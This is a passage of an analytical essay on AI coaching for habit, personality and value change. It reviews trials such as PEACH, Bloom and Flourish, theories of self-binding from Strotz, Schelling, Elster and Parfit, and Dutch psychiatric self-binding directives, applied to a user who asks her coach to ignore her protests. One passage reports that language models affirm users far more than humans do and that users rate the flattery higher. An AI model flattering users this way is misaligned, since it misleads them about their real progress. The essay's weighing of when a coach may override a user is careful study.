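Helping someone form a usable plan takes some skill. *Habit Coach* (Arabi, Koyuturk and colleagues, 2024) describes several versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The first asked open questions about what triggered a habit. In the paper's example, a user who sometimes snacked without thinking couldn't say much more, and the chatbot kept asking for detail. The next version offered an example plan, to take a walk when stressed, and the user came up with listening to music instead. But this version could be rigid, and it left people less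 room for their own insights. Five people used the final version for five days and reported weaker habits afterwards, but the test was far too small to show that it works.

If-then plans target behaviour, but practice may also be the coach's best chance of changing what Nadia wants, as with the scheduled dinners. PEACH's designers similarly hoped that repeated behaviour would turn into habits, and the habits into a lasting trait.

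Reminders and feedback also work mainly on behaviour, and their effect may end when the person stops using the app. They are much better suited to things a coach can count, such as leaving before half past six, than to not caring about rank.

### The PEACH trial

Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested the app on 1,523 adults. Each participant chose to raise or lower one of the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Participants could not choose to raise negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or moody. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) report in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* that the most popular goals were to lower negative emotionality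 (26.7%), raise conscientiousness (26.1%) and raise extraversion (24.6%). Nadia could not have chosen her goal, because how much someone cares about rank is not one of the Big Five.

The coaching lasted three months. The researchers randomly assigned participants to start at once or wait a month, and those who started at once reported greater change. Participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d), and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.52 moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 70% of it.

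Friends, relatives and partners also rated the participants. They saw a smaller change in people who wanted more of a trait (d = 0.35) and no statistically significant change in people who wanted less (d = −0.22). Both the self-reported and the observed changes remained three months after the coaching ended.

These results are encouraging for a scripted chatbot, but the randomized comparison covers only the first month. After that the waiting group started coaching too, so there is no uncoached group to compare against over the full three months. Some of the change could also have happened without coaching, because people may choose to work on a trait when it is at its worst and then drift back to normal. The people on the waiting list did not drift toward their goals, which is some evidence against this, but they waited only four weeks.

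Dropout is a bigger problem. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) report in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* that only 36.2% of participants filled out the questionnaire at the end of coaching, and those who did were somewhat more conscientious from the start. If the people who stayed had changed by 0.52 and those who left had not changed at all, the average change among everyone who started would be about 0.19. At a one-year follow-up, the gains had lasted or grown, but participants dropped out of that too, and those who completed it were more conscientious and less neurotic than those who did not.

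The participants were also unlike Nadia. In the three largest goal groups, the average age was 25, more than half were students, and 93% had no children.

### Which parts of a trait moved

A broad trait such as extraversion has narrower parts, including sociability, assertiveness and energy level. A person could become more sociable without becoming more assertive. Olaru and colleagues compared two kinds of statistical model using data from the 552 people who completed the final questionnaire. One kind treats all the changes as a single shift in the whole trait, while the other lets each part change by a different amount. The single-shift models fitted the self-reports worse for all three of the most popular goals, most clearly for extraversion and conscientiousness.

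| Goal | Part of the trait | Self-reported change at end of coaching (d) | Three months later (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less negative emotionality | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| More conscientiousness | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organization | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
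| More extraversion | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Energy level | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |

Even within these parts, sometimes only some aspects changed. People's depression scores fell because they felt more comfortable with themselves and more optimistic after setbacks, but they did not report feeling sad less often. People working on other traits also became more comfortable with themselves, so this may be a general effect of the coaching.

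Olaru and colleagues suspect that people put their effort into the parts they cared about. The extraversion group was mostly male and mostly single, and its members may have wanted company more than to speak up in meetings. If that is right, someone who asks for a broad change may get only the part that appeals to them most. Nadia, for example, could come to enjoy her evenings more but remain just as interested in rank.

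Allemand and colleagues examined whether these mechanisms caused the change. Each week for 11 weeks, 679 participants reported how they had behaved and felt, and how far they had drawn on strengths, gained insight and practised new behaviour. The analysis compared each person's weekly reports with their own usual level. After a week in which people reported more of the mechanisms than usual, they tended to score slightly higher on the trait they were working on (a standardized effect of 0.07). A higher trait score than usual did not predict more of the mechanisms the following week. This order is consistent with the mechanisms causing the change, although the effect was not significant in the conscientiousness group alone.

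The study could not separate the effects of the mechanisms, because people who reported a lot of one nearly always reported a lot of the others. Within a given week, though, trait change correlated less with insight (0.15) than with practice (0.27) or strengths (0.28). This weakly suggests that doing things matters more than understanding oneself. However, each person rated both the mechanisms and their own trait change at the same time, so a cheerful week could raise both ratings.

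### Coaches that run on language models

A language model can respond to whatever the user says, which PEACH's script could not do. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested what this adds by randomly assigning 54 people to one of two versions of an exercise app for four weeks. Both versions had goal setting, activity tracking, plans and notifications, but only one had a language-model coach. The coach used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for changing instead of giving them advice.

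Both groups became more active, and the number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Data from their wearables showed no clear advantage for the group with the coach, although that group spent more than five times as long in the app. But the people with the coach believed more strongly that exercise was doing them good, enjoyed it more, took a broader view of what counts as activity, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

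Jörke and colleagues suggest that such shifts in mindset come before longer-term changes in behaviour. Their four-week study was too short to test this, and they designed it to explore the app's effects, not to establish differences between the groups. A stronger belief that exercise is healthy is a change in information, whereas enjoying exercise more comes closer to the change in wants that Nadia asked for. Greater kindness to herself might keep Nadia from giving up after a bad week, but it might also make her comfortable with missing dinner.

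A larger trial tested Flourish, a well-being app with a language-model coach. Users record their mood, chat with the coach and get suggestions such as complimenting someone, and the app rewards them with badges and streaks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app or join a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024. By week six, the app users reported more positive feelings than the waiting group (d = 0.33). They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

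I would treat even the positive results with caution.

 

The trends over time for these six outcomes all have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. The waiting group had no other app, so some of the benefit may come from attention or from expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

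Some studies measure only an early step toward change. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 543 people, measured how specific and difficult people's goals were and how committed they felt to them. Letting the chatbot make suggestions had no effect on the main goal outcomes. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), raters compared generic health plans with plans that drew on projections from a person's wearable data. In 71% of 245 comparisons, they thought the personalized plan was more likely to keep people going, but people may not follow a plan even if it looks easy to stick to.

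The wider literature is mixed too. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) reviewed coaching chatbots in health and education and found fairly consistent short-term gains in areas such as physical activity, but inconsistent evidence that gains last. In one ten-week pilot, people exercised more with a simple digital coach, but the gains faded once they used it on their own. In a long trial with children on diets, adding AI did not improve sustained weight loss. The review also found hardly any studies of people who use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as coaches. Models have improved quickly, so older trials may understate what a current coach can do. However, Bloom's activity data suggest that better conversation alone does not guarantee lasting change.

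### Coaching values

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adviser that would deal with values directly, called iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"). A person would adapt a language model using their own records, such as reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and perhaps data on their behaviour. The model would infer what the person values and give its reasons and level of confidence, so that the person could disagree.

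Some argue that earlier proposals for AI moral advisers wrongly treat a person's values as fixed. They say values are fairly stable in the short run but change over the years through experience and choices. An adviser could therefore help people with self-knowledge, by showing them patterns in their conduct that they have missed, and with self-creation, by helping them work out what kind of person they want to be and how to get there.

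The example given for iSAGE is similar to Nadia's case. Alex cares about her family, but her new job brings long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE could use her calendar and email to point out that she is visiting home less often, and suggest video calls. It could also tell her that she has given her career more weight relative to her family over the past year, and let her judge whether this is the person she meant to become.

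But inferring values from conduct is risky for someone like Nadia. Her calendar is full of late meetings, so the system might conclude that she values professional rank more than her children, when her complaint is that she acts on a desire she rejects. It would likewise conclude from the behavior of Frankfurt's unwilling addict that he values the drug. Giubilini and colleagues would let users reject the system's assessment, which helps if they are confident enough to do it. They also note that people can close a gap between their ideals and their conduct by changing either one, so Nadia could close hers by deciding that family never mattered much to her.

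They raise several objections themselves. Bad news about their conduct could discourage people, as when an environmentalist learns how far she falls short and gives up. People may attend only to what the system can measure, or treat moral development as a game. Focusing on self-improvement can also distract people from causes outside themselves, such as a firm that schedules its important meetings at seven. And predicting someone's character might help make the prediction true.

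Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution purely theoretical, and nobody had tested iSAGE when they wrote. Some working coaches do address values. The student well-being coach in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) used values clarification, helping people put into words what matters to them, but the study analysed the conversations and did not measure whether anyone's values changed. The PEACH, Bloom and Flourish trials did not measure lasting change in values either. PEACH's results make such a change more plausible, since personality traits also seem hard to shift, but a person can become more sociable or better organized without changing what they think is worth caring about.

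### What coached people can report about themselves

Suppose Nadia rates how much she cares about rank at 8 out of 10 in January and 4 in June. She may actually care less. She may also be giving the answer that six months of effort were supposed to produce. Allemand and colleagues acknowledge that expectations and wishful thinking could have affected PEACH's self-reports this way. Or she may be using the scale differently. In January she may have compared herself with other parents at the school, but the coach has since had her think about the most driven partners at her firm, and she looks relaxed next to them.

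Olaru and colleagues raise the possibility that reflection exercises change how people interpret the questions. One of their results may be an example. After coaching, people in the extraversion group agreed more strongly that they had an assertive personality, but their answers to the other questions about assertiveness stayed the same. They may have changed in a way those questions don't measure, or they may only have started to describe themselves differently.

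Users' ratings of the coach are even weaker evidence. Potel and Kumashiro describe a study in which 11 language models affirmed users 49% more than humans did, and participants rated the more flattering responses higher. Nadia might rate a coach highly for telling her every week how much she had grown, even if she hadn't.

Observers help, but they can also misjudge change. PEACH's observers knew the participants very well, so they may have dismissed real changes as passing moods. Some may never have seen the relevant behaviour; a sister, for example, rarely sees someone at work. The app also encouraged participants to tell friends and family about their goals, so some observers may have known what change to look for. Colleagues who know nothing about Nadia's plan would be better judges of her ambition than her husband.

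Physical measurements, where they exist, avoid most of these problems. The planned trial in *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* will test a language-model exercise coach by measuring the stiffness of people's arteries, which does not depend on what anyone hopes to report. Values have no such measure, so Nadia's phone can record when she gets home, but not whether she would rather be at the office.

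Her own reports are therefore still necessary, though some are better evidence than others. If she admits that she still minds about rank, that is fairly credible, because it goes against the result she and the coach were working toward. A report is also more credible when it matches a choice that required her to give something up. If the firm offers her the partnership two months after she has switched the coach off, and she turns it down and says she doesn't miss it, that is much better evidence than a low score in June.

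## When may an earlier self bind a later one?

Nadia told her coach that, for six months, it should ignore any request from her to stop. The most famous instruction of this kind comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He orders them to hold their course whatever he does, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he fights the ropes. The crew ignore him until the ship is out of earshot, and then they untie him.

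Ulysses forecasts that he will want something different for a while, finds helpers, tells them to ignore his protests, and sets an end point. The wax matters too, because it keeps the song from affecting his helpers. The ropes restrain his body without changing how much he wants to reach the Sirens, and when he is untied he has the same aims as when he gave the order.

### From Strotz to Elster

Two economists wrote about self-binding in 1956. Thomas Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" dealt with commitments made to gain an advantage over another person. If a buyer can irrevocably commit himself to paying no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. Strotz's "Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization", which opens with lines from the *Odyssey*, dealt with conflicts between a person and his own later selves.

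Strotz imagined someone who makes the spending plan that best fits her present preferences for the coming years and is free to revise it. He showed that she will generally revise it even if everything turns out as she expected. If she doesn't foresee this, she will keep overspending while planning to save later. If she does, she can precommit, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz called the second option consistent planning. Nadia would be planning consistently if, knowing that she never leaves work on time on the evening before a hearing, she promised her children only the other evenings.

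Strotz found precommitment in everyday life, for example in savings clubs that pay poor interest. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He asked why people don't precommit more often, and answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they will give something up to keep their options open.

He also described people whose training has changed their tastes so thoroughly that they no longer have the conflict, so precommitment doesn't appeal to them. Others have only learned to act consistently, and they still binge occasionally. So from the start, the theory included changing one's preferences as an alternative to precommitment.

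Elster took up the subject in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), Elster holds that a person commits herself if she acts now to remove some of her later options, and if doing so is easier than making the right choice later without help. In the notation used for the fox, she replaces the option set F with a smaller set F′ inside it.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster gave several reasons for binding a later self. People may want to protect themselves against passion, self-interest, the pull of immediate rewards, or a future change in their preferences. They may also want to make a threat or promise believable when they would later have reason not to carry it out. His devices include the following, with examples added from Nadia's life.

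| Device | What Nadia might do |
| --- | --- |
| Remove options | Have the coach lock her work email after seven |
| Impose costs | Pay a forfeit for every dinner she misses |
| Set up rewards | Save a weekend away for a month of kept evenings |
| Create delays | Make the coach wait a day before it unlocks anything |
| Stay ignorant | Ask colleagues not to tell her who is up for partner |
| Change preferences | Ask the coach to make rank matter less to her |

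In Elster's account, people may bind themselves to guard against a change in their preferences. Changing their own preferences is also one way to bind themselves, though it fits the account awkwardly because it doesn't change F. In the later book, Elster also doubted his earlier view that societies bind themselves through constitutions, since the people who write a constitution mostly bind others. If Nadia in June is different enough from Nadia in January, the same doubt applies to the idea that she is binding herself.

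### Present bias in numbers

The commonest explanation of why people need binding is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, models it with a single number β between 0 and 1. Write u₀ for how good today is, u₁ for tomorrow, and so on. When days are short enough to ignore ordinary discounting, a person tries to maximize

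u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …).

Everything after today counts at a reduced rate, β, and a typical estimate of β is 0.7. Suppose leaving work at six causes Nadia 8 units of discomfort that evening and brings her 10 units of satisfaction the next day.

- On Tuesday, thinking about Wednesday evening, she gets 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4. She plans to leave at six.
- On Wednesday at six, she gets (0.7 × 10) − 8 = −1. She stays.

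She has learned nothing new. The reversal happens because the downside is now immediate, while the benefit is still in the future. Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals. If each day's delay took a tenth off the value of everything, Nadia would value leaving at 0.9 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday, so she would leave as planned.

On Tuesday, then, Nadia should welcome anything that forces her out of the office on Wednesday. Whether she asks for it depends on how well she knows herself. Laibson distinguishes sophisticated people, who foresee the reversal, from naive ones, who expect to follow the plan. Many people may fall in between. If Nadia thinks her β is 0.85, she predicts a score of (0.85 × 10) − 8 = 0.5 for Wednesday evening, expects to leave, and sees no need for a lock.

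Binding a later self is fairly easy to justify when the problem is present bias. Even on Wednesday at six, Nadia wants to leave on time on Thursday, so her earlier and later selves disagree only about tonight. For this reason, economists commonly treat the bias as an error and judge people's choices by the preferences they would have without it. Her ambition is different because when she wants the partnership, she wants it next year as well as tonight. Present bias gives her a good reason to have the coach ignore a message she types on her way into a late meeting, but little reason to have it ignore a letter in month four about how she wants to live.

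### The case for holding firm

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes the need for binding from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television, but a person who needs binding pays extra for a room where the set doesn't work, because he knows he will want to watch. If he has also made a friend promise to stop him, he might release the friend from that promise at ten o'clock. Schelling asks whether the friend is then still obliged, or even permitted, to keep it.

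His main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby-Dick*. After the whale takes Ahab's leg, three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it. They ignore him, and later in the film he bears them no grudge.

Most people side with the sailors, and Schelling thinks we usually treat friends who ask for help against themselves the same way. If a friend gives us his car keys before a party and drunkenly demands them back at midnight, we feel we owe something to the sober man who asked us to keep them, and we will have to explain ourselves to him in the morning.

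Verbeek gives a reason for binding a later self that applies even when that self is in control. In his retelling, Ulysses is an office worker who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He expects that when his friends call to him, he will sincerely judge an evening with them to be better than dinner with Penelope. He can't be sure that this judgement will be wrong, but he has reason to trust it less than the one he makes now, away from the noise. It is therefore rational for him to settle the matter in advance.

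On Verbeek's account, Ulysses doesn't need a rope, because his decision is itself a reason to walk on. Verbeek takes this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people with limited time and attention need plans that resist reconsideration. Such plans can still be reconsidered when new information turns up. Nadia could have made a plan like that in her head, but her instruction to the coach is stricter because it makes no exception for anything she might learn.

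Another argument for self-binding appeals to freedom. Schelling points out that a free person can give up freedom by making a contract, and that she gains from this because others can then rely on her. Nadia can bind herself to a client for a year, so it seems odd if she can't bind herself to leave at six.

Yet under the American law that Schelling described, Nadia could not bind her later self. A weight-loss resort could not legally hold a guest who asked to leave, even if he had signed up in order to be held. A contract needs another party with an interest in it. Whoever receives a promise can also waive it, so people can drop a promise to themselves at any time. Involving a helper doesn't obviously solve this. If the coach has promised Nadia to ignore her, she received that promise and could normally waive it.

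Schelling reports that Elster suggested a way to tell which self should win. One self typically plans ahead and makes arrangements to restrain the other, which thinks only about the current episode, and Elster's suggestion treats this difference as a basis for calling the planner authentic. This works well for a smoker, but Nadia's ambitious self has also been planning for years. It chose her firm and cultivated the right partners, and it could hire a coach of its own.

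### The case for letting go

Schelling became less sure about Ahab the longer he thought about him. If you hurt someone so that I may live, he says, my thanking you doesn't prove that you did right. He might say now that he would want the hot iron in Ahab's place, but he has nothing to fear, and nobody can test whether he means it. While the iron is burning him, Ahab knows something about the pain that he doesn't know before or after. Schelling eventually concluded that he had no way to work out whether an hour of agony was worth the life it saved, and that he was simply taking sides.

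Strotz remarks that people who precommit should expect to regret it later, at least for a moment, since otherwise they wouldn't have needed to precommit. So if Nadia asks to stop, her request alone doesn't show that the agreement was a mistake, and a helper needs other evidence to judge whether it was.

Perhaps both selves are authentic. Schelling imagines a patient who pleads at night to be allowed to die and says at midday how glad he is that nobody listened. He may be overreacting to the dark at night, or he may have a short memory by day. If both selves count, the helper has to be fair to two parties with opposite needs, and it is a mistake to look for the real one. Strotz had gone further and described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and knows that when he dies, the next will divide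 the money differently. On this view, it is hard to see why the present self should decide permanently for the later ones.

Binding also favors whichever self acts first. Schelling worried that Mr. Hyde might get to the lawyer before Dr. Jekyll. If Nadia had set up her coach the week a rival made partner, she might have asked it to help her stop feeling guilty about missed dinners, and to ignore her if she complained. The clause would have protected that plan just as well.

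Circumstances also change, and a well-made commitment is hard to escape even when there is a good reason to. Schelling's smoker arranges to pay a forfeit if anyone catches him with a cigarette, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Someone who has sworn never to see his children again may need to see them in an emergency. Nadia's husband could lose his job in month three, and the promotion would then matter to the children as well.

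The objection Schelling took most seriously was that other people may force "voluntary" commitments on us. He describes a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a woman convicted of welfare fraud, if she agreed to be sterilized. Employers, schools and spouses could likewise start asking for proof of good intentions once people could provide it. A husband tired of cold dinners, for example, might make Nadia's six-month clause a condition of staying in the marriage.

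Schelling still left room for the law to help. He imagined contracts from which a person could not release the other party, with an inspection whenever the person screamed to get out. The contract would stand if the inspector found that he was screaming only for cigarettes, but presumably might not if he was screaming about something else. Nadia's agreement has no such inspection. Her coach can read what she writes, unlike a crew with wax in their ears, but she has told it that the content makes no difference.

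### Temporary derangement and lasting change

Besides the office worker, Verbeek describes Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting. Mark has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them, and he expects he will too. Like Ulysses, he foresees wanting something he now rejects. But it would be silly for him to vow to avoid girls for life. He has no reason to think his judgement will get worse, and what is good for a boy of eleven isn't always good for one of sixteen. So expecting one's preferences to change is not enough to justify binding a later self. One also needs grounds for trusting the later self's judgement less.

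In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a case that is harder to classify. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose that in middle age he asks her to consent.

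Parfit thought the wife could reasonably believe her husband can't release her. She made her promise to the young man he used to be, who in a sense is no longer there. This fits Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and values. These connections weaken over time, so it can be natural to speak of a "later self" as if he were someone else.

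This explains how a promise could survive the husband's attempt to waive it, but it also weakens the young man's claim. If the middle-aged man is to that extent somebody else, the young man was giving away land that would belong to somebody else. Some of our sympathy for the young man also probably comes from our concern for the peasants. If a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him free his tenants, and then became a socialist at forty, few people would want her to keep the promise. In Nadia's case, too, it is easy to side with the self who wants to be at home with her children, for reasons unrelated to which self came first.

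Temporary derangement and a lasting change of mind call for different answers because the earlier self returns only in the first case. When the crew unties Ulysses, he is again the man who gave the order, and he has to live with whatever they allowed him to do. Ignoring his pleas frustrates him for an hour but protects the rest of his life by his own standards. The young Russian will not return, so if his wife refuses the older man's request, the older man has to live with the result for the rest of his life, and by his standards it is a loss.

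It also matters whether the two selves still share any major concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* focuses on people who keep large, lasting concerns but make choices over time that serve those concerns badly. It sets aside people so transformed that no such concern remains, for whom inconsistency may be inevitable. A helper can appeal to a lasting concern when overruling someone, but the Russian no longer has that concern.

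How long a state lasts is only a rough guide, though. Schelling's patient changes back and forth every day, so both of his states are temporary. An addiction can last for decades without anyone taking it for a considered change of view. To justify ignoring a protest, we need an independent reason to think that the person's judgement has failed, and psychiatrists have had to decide what counts as such a reason.

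### Self-binding in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder often have long periods of good health between episodes of mania and depression. During a severe episode they may refuse treatment that they would want when well. A self-binding directive is a document in which someone consents in advance to involuntary treatment in a future crisis. As the German interview study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, people can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

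The Netherlands has had explicit legal rules for these directives since 2008 and revised them in 2020. The act, published by the Dutch official gazette service, Officiële Bekendmakingen, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to make one if they can reasonably weigh their own interests in the matter. An independent doctor or other approved expert must confirm that they can. The person and a clinician then write down when compulsory care should start, what it may consist of, its maximum length, when it must stop, how long the directive remains valid, and which relatives the clinicians should contact.

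Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) report in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that, when a crisis comes, a judge also has to authorize the treatment after a review by a second, independent psychiatrist.

The Dutch rule on changing a directive is especially relevant to Nadia. People can amend or withdraw a directive before it expires, but only by repeating the steps they took to make it, including getting independent confirmation that they can weigh their interests. So someone who is well can withdraw at any time, while someone in the middle of a manic episode probably can't.

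Germany treats withdrawal differently because people there can use advance directives to refuse psychiatric treatment, even during involuntary commitment. They can revoke these directives without any formality. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, since refusing treatment in advance can be very dangerous and revoking the refusal usually isn't. By that reasoning, withdrawal should be harder when its consequences are more serious. If Nadia's coach lets her stop, she goes back to wanting a promotion, which is much less serious than a psychiatric emergency.

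Under Dutch law, one purpose of compulsory care is also to restore people's mental health so that they regain as much autonomy as possible (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). The treatment is supposed to make them able to decide for themselves again, including about the directive.

In practice few people have a self-binding directive. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had made directives, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. Most of the users and professionals said the main benefit was greater autonomy. Many valued being able to start treatment before things became dangerous. A psychologist described a patient who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because waiting could double the length of her stay. The policy expert said that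 for some people, just having a directive gave them enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

The interviewees also described directives that clinicians couldn't find in a crisis, couldn't carry out, or didn't follow. A comparison of three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that Dutch court authorization can take more than four weeks, which defeats the purpose of treating people early. Van Melle and colleagues recruited users through the professionals who treated them, so people with bad experiences may have been less likely to take part.

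In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) used a much larger UK survey, with answers from 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it. The team then analysed the reasons 565 of them gave.

| View | People who gave reasons | Most common reason |
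| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Their thinking is distorted when they are unwell (89% of this group) |
| Undecided | 37 (7%) | Practical worries about writing or using the directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | The same practical worries (51%) |

Supporters often described becoming a different person during an episode. One, who had already given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Among opponents, 40% thought their own thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and 40% thought that binding people could violate their rights or dignity. One opponent enjoyed being manic and got a lot done when manic. This person considered depression the destructive part of the illness, but expected a psychiatrist to insist on treating the mania too.

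The survey has clear limits. Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it or the version for carers, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. However, a third of them had experienced involuntary detention themselves, and the rate was higher among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%).

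Most respondents also seemed to assume that clinicians would use a directive only once the person could no longer make treatment decisions. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with a proposal to enforce directives whether or not the person can still make those decisions, which they call the most controversial model. Nadia's clause follows that model, so support for binding people who have lost this ability is poor evidence of support for an agreement like hers.

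### Do people bind themselves well?

Outside psychiatry, economists have studied how people respond when offered commitments. In a 2006 study by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, a bank in the Philippines offered some customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of the customers offered it opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

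In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher commitment with Filipino smokers. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months and lost it to charity if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% of those offered the contract accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. Because so few signed, this implies a large effect on those who did.

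Commitments can also backfire. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let savers in the Philippines choose their own penalty for missing regular deposits. The offer greatly increased average savings at the bank, but 55% of the people who signed defaulted on the contract and incurred the penalty. They probably knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so set penalties too small to stop them from defaulting.

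Wanting a commitment may not be a sign of needing one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalized them for going too seldom and others that penalized them for going too often. Many accepted the first kind and exercised more as a result. But about half of them also accepted a contract to go less, and it is hard to think of a self-control problem that calls for both. How present-biased people were had little to do with whether they signed up, and teaching them about their own inconsistency made them less likely to do so. Some may have accepted because commitment sounds admirable.

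These people agreed to a commitment, but in ordinary markets, pure commitments that economists didn't design are rare. Laibson's short list of them includes web-blocking software and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Even in experiments, people who accept a commitment are seldom willing to pay for it.

Naivety is part of the reason, as when Nadia expected to leave on Wednesday and didn't. But binding may also help less than it seems to. Laibson gives the example of a worker who chooses how much effort, e, to make. Her effort lowers her welfare by e²/2 today and raises it by e tomorrow. For any future day she wants e = 1, but when the day comes she chooses e = β, or 0.7. By her own long-run standard, the value of the day falls from 0.5 to 0.455, a loss of 9%. That loss is worth avoiding, but a small fee or an inconvenient deadline could easily outweigh the benefit.

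*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) models a chore that takes an hour. The hour costs $20 on average but much more on a busy day, and each day of delay costs $5. In this example, even someone who fully understands their present bias does better without a deadline, because the deadline may fall on a busy day. With other numbers, a free commitment is worth making, but in most of those cases it is no longer worth making if it costs $5 to set up.

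Laibson adds that free or nearly free commitments might attract more people. An AI coach can offer one in a sentence during the setup chat. That would help people who were put off mainly by the trouble of arranging a contract, but it would also remove an obstacle that gave people like the gym members a reason to hesitate.

### Nadia's agreement as a Ulysses contract

On paper, Nadia's agreement has all four parts of the Ulysses story, but the details differ.

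| Feature | Ulysses | Dutch directive | Nadia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | The song will madden him | Earlier episodes may show what to expect | Her resolve will fade |
| Helper | The crew | Clinicians, with a judge's approval | The coach |
| Protests to ignore | All of them, while he can hear the song | Refusals in the crisis described | All of them, for six months |
| End point | The ship is out of earshot | Stated conditions and a maximum length | A date |
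| Who judges it afterwards | The same man | A person restored to health, if treatment works | A woman with different wants, if coaching works |

Nadia's forecast is reasonable, since she knows how hearing about a rival's promotion affects her. The coach binds her less firmly than a rope would if she can delete the app. Her clause has a clear end point, but it is unrelated to the state that was supposed to make her unreliable. Ulysses stays tied up only while he can hear the song, whereas Nadia's clause also applies in every calm week between her bad evenings.

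Only some of her likely protests resemble his. A message she sends at eleven at night, an hour after bad news, probably reflects a passing state, and she may well be glad in the morning that the coach didn't act on it. A delay of a day or two would be enough. If she writes in month four that she has thought it over and values her work more than she had realized, she is closer to Mark or the middle-aged Russian. Under the Dutch rules, a competent person who objected that calmly could withdraw.

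She might also object because the coaching is working. Suppose that by May she cares much less about rank, and finds that daily conversations about her character are taking up time she would rather spend with her children. The clause would then override the preference she set out to acquire. The Ulysses story has no parallel to this, because his ropes were not meant to change him.

For the same reason, Nadia's thanks in July would count for less than Ulysses's. If she still wants the partnership and resents the coaching, it has failed by the terms of the agreement, but that doesn't show that her resentment is mistaken. Her decision in January therefore has to provide more of the justification than Ulysses's order did.

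## Which self should an AI coach obey when the person changes their mind?

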